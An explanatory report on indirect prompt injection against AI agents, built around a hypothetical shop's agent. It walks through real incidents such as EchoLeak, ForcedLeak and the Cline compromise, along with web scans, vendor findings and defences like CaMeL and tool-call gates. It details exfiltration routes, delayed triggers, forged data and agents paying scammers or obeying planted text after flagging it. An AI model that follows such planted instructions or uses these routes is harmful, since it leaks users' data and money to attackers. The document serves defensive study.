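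An attack can spread between agents that have no direct contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, where each person had a private assistant that could not message the others. People passed documents to one another and asked their assistants to read or write them. A poisoned document put an instruction into one assistant's memory, the assistant copied it into the next document it wrote, and a colleague's assistant picked it up there. In the larger groups, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hops.

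A simple formula from the study of epidemics shows when such chains die out:

$$R = m \times q$$

where $m$ is the number of times other agents read something that an infected agent wrote, $q$ is the chance that each reading infects the reader, and $R$ is the number of new infections that each infected agent causes on average. If $R$ is below 1, the spread stops by itself. In the quietest simulated groups, an assistant received 1.2 documents from others on average, and in the busiest 4.6. As every document received is one that somebody passed on, $m$ is at most about the same. The attack would then need $q$ above 83% to keep spreading in a quiet group but only about 22% in a busy one. This is a rough calculation, since documents written before the infection don't count and the same two assistants may exchange several.

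The main doubt about this experiment is that the text relied on an outside service to survive so many hops. The planted instruction told each assistant to send its documents through this service, which the attacker ran and used to insert a fresh copy of the attack. When assistants had to carry the text by memory alone, it degraded at every hop. The researchers argue that outside access is common and note that OpenClaw allows it by default, but an organisation could remove this mechanism by limiting where its agents can send data. The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model, and the users' tasks followed a script.

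The shop's agent talks to only one other agent, the manufacturer's, so an attack is unlikely to spread through many agents, but it can do harm by passing from one to the other. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* describes how one compromised agent can steer another that has different access, so that a theft is spread over several ordinary-looking actions. Suppose a customer plants instructions in a warranty claim that the manufacturer's agent reads, and that agent tells the shop's agent to pay a refund. The shop sees a request from a business partner, but a customer effectively wrote it, so the shop should give it no more authority than it would give the customer.

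### A company that wants its product chosen

An attacker may be a thief who wants to take the customer's address unnoticed. It may also be a company that wants the customer to buy a product the agent might recommend, and every fact on the company's page can be true. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, published in October 2026, studies this second kind of attacker against proactive agents, which offer advice and next steps without being asked each time.

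The company influences the agent through the text it publishes about its own product. It knows nothing about the individual user, so the planted text gives general directions: keep this product in focus, connect it to what you know about the user, and offer help with the next step. The agent, which does know about the user, then makes the personal argument itself, and the company never sees the user's private information.

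In the experiment, an agent running on GPT-5 helped simulated users choose among three options, such as travel offers or software. Each of the three test environments had 144 combinations of task, user and difficulty, and six models played the users. With all three directions, the share of users who chose the company's product rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in the first environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in the second and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third. The table breaks down the results by direction for the runs in which GPT-5 also played the user.

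| What the planted text asked for | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral text) | 11.8% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Focus on the product | 43.8% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Focus, and a link to the user's own needs | 79.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| Focus, and an offer of further help | 34.0% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
| All three | 88.2% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

Offering help without a personal link did slightly worse than focus alone. The personal link added most where the agent didn't already use the user's details. In a follow-up test that replayed 43 of the agent's proposals, the simulated user accepted 90.7% of those that matched the product to a real need and none of those that described a configuration the user didn't want, however long the text.

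These percentages are not forecasts of what people would do, because the users were language models and the tasks were synthetic. The company's product always met the user's core requirements, so the experiment only shows steering between reasonable options. Only one company planted such text at a time, and the effects might partly cancel out if all three did.

The threat is still easy to overlook because the usual tests cannot detect it. The agent makes no forbidden tool call and leaks nothing, and the user approves the choice, so a program that looks for unauthorised actions would record an attack success rate of 0%. To detect it, the shop would have to compare how often its agent recommends a kettle after reading the seller's own description and after reading a plain list of the same facts. A seller who depends on the shop for income has more to lose from discovery than a thief, but he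 can also defend each recommendation as ordinary advertising. The shop could influence a customer's personal assistant in the same way whenever the assistant reads its catalogue.

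## What have real attacks looked like?

Companies already plant text to make other people's agents recommend them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) found 1,040 planted instructions on the internet that promoted a product or other content. Only 13 were meant to steal data, the usual goal of attacks in experiments.

There are three kinds of evidence about real attacks. Some researchers show that an attack works on a product people use, typically by testing it on their own accounts. Others search public web pages for planted instructions, usually without learning whether any agent obeyed them. In a very few cases, the only ones with victims, somebody has attacked someone else's agent and gained something from it.

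### Flaws that researchers found in live products

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. EchoLeak, an attack made public in June 2025, needed only an email to one of those employees, who did not have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email alongside internal documents and follow the email's instructions. McHugh, who works for a security vendor, stresses that the attack used only access that Copilot already had.

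The data left the company in the address of an image, which the employee's software sent out when it loaded the image to display Copilot's answer. Copilot removed links from its answers to prevent this, but missed one written in an unusual way. The software also loaded content only from approved addresses, but the attack used a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, and Microsoft's servers passed the request on.

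In August 2025, researchers showed that a calendar invitation could hijack Google's assistant. According to Brodt and colleagues, the planted text could make the assistant operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom. The attack also got round a defence in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, so that planted text cannot add new actions. The attacker planted an instruction to act later, for example once the user said thanks. When the user did so, the assistant was handling a new message from someone it trusted, so it carried out the action.

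ForcedLeak, from July 2025, is the attack closest to the shop's situation. It targeted Salesforce's Agentforce, which runs agents that work with a company's customer records. The attacker filled in a web form meant for prospective customers, and an agent later read the entry. The data could then be sent to a web domain that was still on the approved list although its registration had expired, so anyone could buy the domain for $5.

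| Case | Attacker | Foothold | Authority used | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anyone who can email an employee | The employee's mailbox | Copilot's access to company data | Approved addresses cannot leak data |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who can send an invitation | The user's calendar | The assistant's control of devices and other apps | Planted text is harmless once the assistant has finished the request in which it read it |
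| ForcedLeak | Anyone who can fill in a web form | A customer record | The agent's access to customer records | An address approved once stays safe |

All three attackers were outsiders who wrote content that the agent retrieved, like the shop's sellers and reviewers. The third was also in the position of a customer who writes a delivery note. In two of the three cases, the company had a list of approved addresses, and the attacker found a way to send data through it. Such a list needs upkeep because an address can change owners.

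### Thirty-six cases in seven stages

Brodt and colleagues sorted 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 into a "promptware kill chain". Promptware is their word for prompts that behave like malware, and a kill chain is the sequence of steps in an attack. The last column counts the cases that reached each stage, using the paper's case-by-case list.

| Stage | What happens | Cases |
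|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would normally refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text gets the model to find out what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one interaction | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the hijacked agent | 2 |
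| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data | 36 |

The paper reports at least 21 cases with four or more stages in its abstract, but at least 15 in its introduction. The correct number is 22. Thirteen cases reached four stages, nine reached five, and none went further. The figure of 15 covers only the cases from 2025 and January 2026, and the other seven date from 2024.

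| Period | Cases | With four or more stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 4.0 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily become more complex. However, the increase since 2024 is small, and the earlier jump rests on three cases from 2023. They also chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so the average complexity could rise because researchers put more effort into impressive demonstrations, even if criminals did nothing new.

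The count also depends on a broad definition of persistence, which includes text that stays in a mailbox or document until an agent retrieves it. If such text didn't count, five of the 22 cases, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, would drop from four stages to three. EchoLeak could drop to two, because McHugh classifies it mainly as abuse of access the agent already had, which requires no jailbreak.

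The scheme is more useful for finding places to stop an attack than for measuring how advanced the attack is. For example, if the danger is a false rule in the shop agent's memory, the shop can check what the agent stores as well as what it reads. The paper's list also shows which products attract researchers. Coding assistants account for seven of the 21 most recent cases, probably because they can run code and often have access to passwords.

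### Planted instructions on the open web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. Many of the matches came from articles explaining prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to assess whether each text belonged on the page where it appeared. People then checked the results.

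Most of the genuine cases were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts at data theft and some commands to delete a user's files, but judged them crude. It concluded that attackers were not yet widely using the more advanced published techniques.

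Google's most quoted figure is a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's report gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could reflect a few new experiments (a rise from 25 cases to 33) or a wave of attacks (a rise from 25,000 to 33,000).

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches individually or in groups of similar ones. They found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two databases of internet servers brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the instructions were for, and one instruction can have several aims.

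| Aim | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI agents | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a site, product, business or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

In the Common Crawl part of the data, site operators had planted 80.6% of the instructions. People who contribute content to someone else's platform, such as job advertisers, had planted 17.6%, and users writing comments had planted 1.8%. The last two groups correspond to the shop's sellers and reviewers. So most real "attackers" on the web are site owners who don't want AI reading their pages, and few security experiments include them.

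The researchers also tested 100 of the texts on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models that received the page as plain text followed it 8% of the time, whereas commercial models of undisclosed size did so in 0.6% of runs overall. Plain text is riskier because it removes the formatting that shows an instruction was hidden from human readers. The shop's catalogue tool probably returns descriptions as plain text, so the shop's agent wouldn't see that formatting either.

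In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The test covers only summaries, without tools, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent would send an email or make a payment.

Both searches undercount attacks, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and some sites may show planted text only to AI agents. Searching for known phrases also favours crude attacks. A kettle description that politely directs the agent to email a "warranty partner" might contain none of those phrases.

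### What the security companies found

Three companies that sell protection against these attacks have published examples. They have a commercial reason to make the threat look large, and their evidence often doesn't fully support their conclusions.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes thirteen live cases. The most interesting is a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount, invented customer comments and hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. This attacker has a clear way to make money, unlike most of those in the web scans. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker. In its wider data, the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%).

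In April 2026, Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Some of the payloads were meant to steal an API key (a password for software), delete files, or send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani calls the PayPal text a weaponised payload. Others look more like jokes. One asks for a poem about corn, and another is next to a developer's label calling it "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as camouflage. The text asking for the API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest. Sewani does not show any agent obeying any of the ten.

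Sewani also argues that the same wording on several sites points to organised tooling, but copying would explain it equally well. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of planted instructions, and many of those came from site owners trying to protect their content. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

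Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks closer to criminal activity. One group of sites posed as documentation for software, including a Python library that programmers might search for. The attackers filled the pages with search terms so that agents would find them, a step many experiments skip. Hidden text presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix an error. The page also offered the licence openly to human visitors, so it would have been a scam even without AI agents.

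Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, which had browsing and payment tools, using 26 different models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests took place in a sandbox with no real money, and Zscaler deliberately gave the agent no spending limit. Zscaler reported a single outcome for each model rather than a success rate, so the results don't show how often the four would pay or whether the other 22 would keep refusing.

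A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. When Zscaler also supplied the official site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it saw only the fake page. Having a known genuine source therefore seems to help, so the shop could give its agent the official contact details of every seller and courier.

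Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact" but documents no victim. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, so Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The OECD's incident database nonetheless has an AI-generated entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), which says that the campaigns caused financial losses. An incident count based on this database would therefore include a theft that Zscaler's report does not establish.

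The companies' lists also overlap. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the PayPal site, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site selling running shoes. Adding the lists together would count these sites twice and overstate the threat.

### The Cline compromise

Brodt and colleagues date the first real financial loss from promptware to November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The attacker prompted the agent directly, using techniques that included posing as an administrator. But Freysa was a public game that invited people to talk the agent out of its money, so there was no victim in the ordinary sense.

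The compromise of Cline in early 2026 affected people who had not agreed to anything. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of users. On December 21, 2025, its developers added an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort problem reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer it used. The security researcher Adnan Khan describes in *Clinejection* (2026) how the program around the agent copied each report's title straight into the agent's prompt.

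The agent had few permissions in Cline's project, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the software that published new versions each night. An attacker who controlled the agent could put altered files in the cache. The publishing software would then load them and expose the credentials for releasing Cline to the public. The shop would have a similar weakness if its chat agent could write to a folder from which the payment system loaded code.

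Khan reported the flaw on January 1 and followed up three times, but got no reply that addressed it. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes after he published his findings on February 9, but somebody had already used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used GitHub's archives to recover a deleted report that was filed on January 28 with planted instructions in its title. The wording followed Khan's tests, which anyone could see in a public copy of the project.

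Cline then tried to cancel all its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong one, according to its *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). On February 17, somebody used the remaining credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose weaknesses several researchers have studied. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites about 4,000 downloads, though fewer people may have been affected because automated systems also download software.

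Rizwan reports that the release contained no malicious code and that nobody stole user data. He also says OpenClaw poses no security risk, which seems too generous for an agent that people never chose to install and that can control their computers. The attacker could have installed malware just as easily.

Bargury thinks the attacker was probably seeking bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. The same account had tested a project that another company, New Relic, had set up for bounty hunters, and the release was harmless. The evidence linking the January report to the stolen credential is strong but indirect, because the attacker deleted the files containing the commands and Bargury could not recover them. Khan also found unexplained failures in the nightly publishing runs between January 31 and February 3 that matched the traces of a known cache-poisoning tool.

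Cline's fixes were mostly ordinary software security measures. It removed the agent and stopped using the cache in any process that handles publishing credentials. Each release now needs proof of where it was built instead of a long-lived credential, and staff must test that a cancelled credential no longer works. Rizwan says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. If Cline had answered Khan's first message, it would have closed the hole almost four weeks before the attack.

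### Real attackers and those in experiments

Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in Khan's planted title in every attempt on his copy of the project, although it had been the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition, where only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. The settings differed in at least two ways. Khan asked the agent to install a helper tool, which looks like normal work for a coding agent, and Cline's own software put the title in the prompt rather than in a document the agent retrieved. Many research threat models assume that the prompt is safe and that attackers control only tool results, so a defence built on that assumption would have treated the attacker's title as trusted.

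Researchers often make the pessimistic assumption that an attacker knows the agent's prompt and tools. That was true for Cline, whose project is public, so anyone could read both before writing an attack. Most people who plant text in web pages know far less, since they can't tell which agent will visit or what it can do. This may be one reason their texts seldom work. The shop is between the two, because outsiders can't read its agent's code but can test the agent by posing as customers.

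Most planted text on the web is also static. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies of some pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained a planted instruction. The person who attacked Cline succeeded with much less effort than automated attackers make in experiments, making several attempts over a few days and starting from wording that a researcher had already tested.

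The small number of known victims is weak evidence that successful attacks are rare. People noticed the Cline attack because the attacker published a new version of a popular program. If a seller collected customers' addresses from the shop's agent, nothing would appear in public, and the customers would have no reason to connect a later scam with a question about a kettle. The rate of one planted instruction per 124,000 web pages doesn't show that the shop's risk is low either, because most of those instructions were written for any AI that might read them, while a dishonest seller writes for one agent whose job he knows.

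## Which defences hold against which attackers?

A filter that screened only tool outputs would have missed the attack on Cline. Other defences also rely on some party to be honest, and an attacker in that party's position can get past them. Before the shop installs a defence, it should find out whose honesty the defence depends on.

Current defences are of four kinds: training or steering the model to ignore planted instructions, having a classifier or a second model look for attacks, keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, and having ordinary software check each tool call before it runs. The table rates an example of each against the shop's attackers. "Yes" means the defence should stop most unauthorised actions by that attacker. Researchers have tested these defences mostly against attackers like the seller, so the other rows are largely inferences from how each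 defence works.

| Attacker | Steering the model (CounterSteer) | Classifier on tool outputs | Separate planner (CaMeL) | Check on each tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | No | No | No | Yes, unless she lies about something the shop can't verify |
| Outsider whose text a customer pastes into the chat | No | No | No | Yes, if the call breaks a fixed rule |
| Seller or reviewer | Mostly | Crude attacks only | Yes, except for what the agent says | Yes, except for what the agent says |
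| Courier | In tool outputs, not in the tool description | In tool outputs, not in the tool description | In tool outputs, not in the tool description | Yes, except for what the courier's own tool does |
| Another user through shared memory, or another agent | Only if the text arrives as tool output | Only if the text arrives as tool output | Only if the shop labels the text as untrusted | Yes, if the call breaks a fixed rule |
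| Help-desk employee who edits a refund article | Perhaps | Unlikely, because a false rule looks like a real one | Only if the shop labels articles as untrusted | Yes, unless he can also edit the rules or the records |

### Steering the model while it reads

Training a model to resist planted instructions helps against known attacks, but adaptive attackers have broken models trained this way. CounterSteer, which Russinovich published in September 2026, changes the model's internal activity as it reads and leaves the weights unchanged.

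Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Russinovich collected pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. The average difference between the representations in the two sets gives a direction $\hat d$ associated with treating text as an instruction. He kept a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer embedded instructions. This test ruled out one candidate that distinguished attacks cleanly, because about 30% of attacks succeeded whether or not it was subtracted.

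When the agent is in use, the software replaces the activity $h$ at every token of every tool result with

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma\hat d \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical spread of activity along $\hat d$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The fraction turns the arrow away from $\hat d$, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ restores its original length. The edit happens at a few chosen layers. Because it applies to all tool results, there is no detector for an attacker to fool.

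The table shows Russinovich's results on a fixed set of 180 AgentDojo cases.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks, as a share of the undefended agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

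The defence also held up fairly well when the attacker adapted. An automated attacker that rewrote its texts against the defended gpt-oss-20b succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% without the defence. When Russinovich gave an attacker the exact direction and strength, the attacker compromised 2 of 52 cases, though it could only add text to the end of an existing attack.

On gpt-oss-20b, every AgentDojo attack that still worked against CounterSteer exploited a request in which the user had told the agent to follow the retrieved text. CounterSteer is weaker against attacks that change a detail of a legitimate call, which succeeded in 13 of 18 cases in a search over 24 wordings per case. Russinovich found that the model quotes the planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopts it. By then the sentence is the model's own text, which CounterSteer doesn't edit. A version of the model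 trained to resist injection failed in only 1 of the 18 cases, but it had seen the same families of wording in training.

CounterSteer has other drawbacks for a shop. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned about steered text, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and its score for following instructions fell by 15.2. The shop's knowledge base consists largely of instructions that the agent should follow, so the edit could make the agent worse at applying the refund rules. The shop would also have to run the model itself instead of renting it. The edit doesn't apply to chat messages, so it offers no protection against a dishonest customer or a malicious email that an honest customer pastes in.

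### Classifiers and model judges

Russinovich also tested three classifiers that screen text before the agent reads it. On gpt-oss-20b, 48.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence. PIGuard cut this to 1.1%, but the agent completed only 58.2% as many ordinary tasks. A classifier based on the DeBERTa language model cut it to 3.4%, but the agent completed only 47.2% as many. PromptGuard-2 did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed, but 20.5% of attacks still succeeded.

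PIGuard's low attack success rate also depends on the attacker. *AutoDojo* tested ten defences with an attacker that rewrites its text up to six times, learning each time only how often the text worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, but the rewritten ones succeeded 28.0% of the time.

Attacks succeed much more often when the user's request leaves more to outside content. *AutoDojo* divides requests into those that name the action and all its details, those that leave details to outside content ("pay the bill in this file"), and those that leave the action itself open ("do everything on my to-do list"). Against PIGuard, rewritten attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request was complete and 54.2% when the action was open. When the user asks the agent to do whatever a page says, the planted text doesn't have to look like a command.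 A customer who writes "sort out my return the way the seller's page describes" therefore exposes the shop more than one who writes "refund order 1234".

A model judge can look at the agent's proposed actions instead of the incoming text. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides the retrieved text from the judge so that the text cannot hijack the judge too. The judge works from the system prompt, the user's request, and a record of earlier calls with short summaries of their results. It checks whether the tool suits the assistant's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the call's details match the people and accounts the user named. If a call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to correct it.

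Across seven kinds of hand-written attack, this defence reduced attack success to 0.65% on average, and the agent's task success fell by only 1.45 points. All the direct attacks tested also failed, but those tests used simple language tasks in which the user's message carried a second, unrelated instruction. A customer with a false story asks for something that fits the assistant's role and her own request, so the judge might well approve it. The agent's corrected call also runs without a second inspection, so an agent still under the attacker's influence could repeat the forbidden call.

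Judges face a different problem when the attacker changes the agent's beliefs rather than its goal. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that looks like trusted data. For example, the model might mistake part of a product review for a separate record written by the shop's staff. The shop's software stores the review as one customer's text, but the model has to guess the structure.

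With no added defence, AgentDojo's standard planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time against an agent running GPT-5.2, while forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. The classifier Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 forgeries. AlignmentCheck, a judge that compares the agent's actions with the user's request, reduced the success rate of forged data only to 45.4%, because the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

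### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, stops outside text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 suggestion to use two models with different powers. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how CaMeL works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value, but it cannot call tools or send instructions to the privileged model.

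When a customer asks whether the kettle suits an induction hob, the program would fetch the product page, get a yes or no from the quarantined model, and write a reply. If the seller's description contains an instruction to email the customer's address to someone, the program won't follow it, because it has no step that sends email.

The separation alone doesn't protect the details of a planned action. If a customer asks for a refund and the program takes the account number from a seller's page, the seller can supply his own account number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels and allows or denies the call. The shop's policy could deny any refund to an account number that came from a seller's text.

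CaMeL is weakest against the customer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that the design treats the user's first message as harmless. If a customer asks for a refund she isn't owed, the privileged model will write a program that pays it, and the labels will correctly show that the request came from the user. Tallam and Miller propose screening the message for suspicious phrases, which might catch commands but not lies. They also point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output, so a false claim about a rival's kettle could pass through as an ordinary value.

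Tool makers are also a problem because the privileged model has to know what the tools do to use them, so it presumably reads the courier's tool description directly. Text from other agents is easier to handle. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to several cooperating agents and treats content that arrives through another agent's output as untrusted data.

Planning before reading makes an agent less flexible. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, report that agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL in its main configuration and 84% without it, and that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. Tallam and Miller give 67% for CaMeL, probably from an earlier version of the CaMeL paper. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on another benchmark, where tasks are open-ended and later steps depend on what the agent finds. The shop's tasks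 fall somewhere between those in the two benchmarks. If a refund article may require a photo for some products and not for others, the program has to allow for both before the agent reads the article.

Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL against forged data. Without labels, its two models let 25.0% of attacks through, because the forged data caused the quarantined model to return the wrong value. Adding labels only reduced this to 23.1%, because a bug dropped them when the quarantined model extracted a value. Only the strict version, which also tracks indirect influences between values, stopped every attack. The table compares it with two other defences.

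| Defence | Forged data succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to the names of genuine data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

An agent that fails at nearly two thirds of ordinary tasks is no use for customer service. The shop could reserve strict tracking for a few tool calls, such as refunds, where the origin of the account number matters more than flexibility.

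### Checking each call before it runs

A check outside the model doesn't depend on why the model made a request. Many agents lack one, as Mellafe Zuvic found in his June 2026 study of three common toolkits. He hard-coded a compromised model's output as a request to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and passed it to LangChain with a simulated payment system. LangChain's standard code carried out the request, and a test with LlamaIndex had the same result. For the third toolkit, Stripe's, he read only the public code, so Stripe's own servers may add checks he didn't see.

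His remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call. The tool must be on an approved list, restricted details such as account numbers must match approved values, the amount must be below a ceiling, and the call must carry a key that prevents duplicates where one is required. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. It refused the same payout request because the attacker's account wasn't approved. It also blocked 48 prepared attempts to get round it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that revised its attempts after each refusal. These trials were small, and an earlier prototype wrongly accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as an amount.

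The model must not be able to influence the rules. If the shop let its agent add accounts to the approved list, a planted instruction could make the agent add the seller's account and then request the refund.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, check calls against richer rules, including rules about what has already happened. They write these in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For a proposed call in context $c$, the decision is

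$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r} r(c) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \text{no error}$$

LeanGuard allows a tool call only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, and no prohibition applies. In one example, planted text in a tool output leads a shop agent to try to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed that exact exchange. Text saying that she has confirmed it makes no difference, because the check uses the shop's records rather than the conversation.

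Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. The proof doesn't show that the rules match what the shop wants, or that the shop's records are accurate.

On seven domains of DTap, with five small to medium Qwen models, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents in this test were allowed to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything, so a shop agent, for example, could not pay any refunds, whether right or wrong. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely involve changes, success on them was almost the same with the check (75.1%) as without it (75.3%), and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

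A second test gave the agents rules under which they could actually do their jobs. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms, unprotected agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. LeanGuard let none through. When LeanGuard also explained why it had refused a call, task success was 70.9%, against 72.7% without the check, a difference that could be due to chance. However, τ²-bench doesn't plant attacks in what the agent reads, and the DTap test, which did include attacks, had no usable permissions. Neither test therefore measured usable permissions under attack, the combination the shop needs.

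Checks on tool calls also miss harm done through the agent's replies. In DTap's customer service and travel tasks, attacks that work through the reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it.

Writing the rules is harder than it sounds. The three τ²-bench domains needed 45 rules for 43 tools. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules and found that 37% of the candidate rules for airlines and 13% of those for retail were unusable. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before doing anything into a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the user was authenticated. Simple automatic checks caught such mistakes.

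With the repaired rules, no attack on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded, compared with 46.5% without them, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Three rules covered nine kinds of attack, because seven of them depended on whether the user had named the recipient. Progent, which writes new rules for each request, let 5.6% of attacks succeed. Most of its failures involved requests such as "pay the bill" that don't name an account, a kind of vagueness that also helped *AutoDojo*'s attacker. On such requests, Yu and colleagues' rules blocked the attacker, but in one task they also blocked the genuine payment.

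Like CaMeL, their gate treats the user's input as trusted. A customer's confirmation protects her against the seller, but to protect itself against her, the shop needs rules that check its own records, such as the order's owner and delivery date. These rules can't establish whether the kettle arrived cracked, so the shop can only make lying less profitable, for example by asking for a photo or capping refunds that rely on the customer's word.

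### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) gives a quicker way to spot a dangerous agent. It warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, because an agent with all three can leak the private data to whoever wrote the untrusted content.

The shop's agent has all three, since it reads orders and sellers' descriptions and can send email. The shop could break the combination by limiting each chat to the current customer's records and each email to the address on her order. It would also have to block less obvious ways to send data out, like the image address that EchoLeak used. The seller could then no longer collect customers' addresses, but he could still plant text that diverts a customer's refund to his own account. Willison's rule doesn't cover that attack because no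 private data leaves the shop.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

The shop has three ways to comply, and each leaves an attack open.

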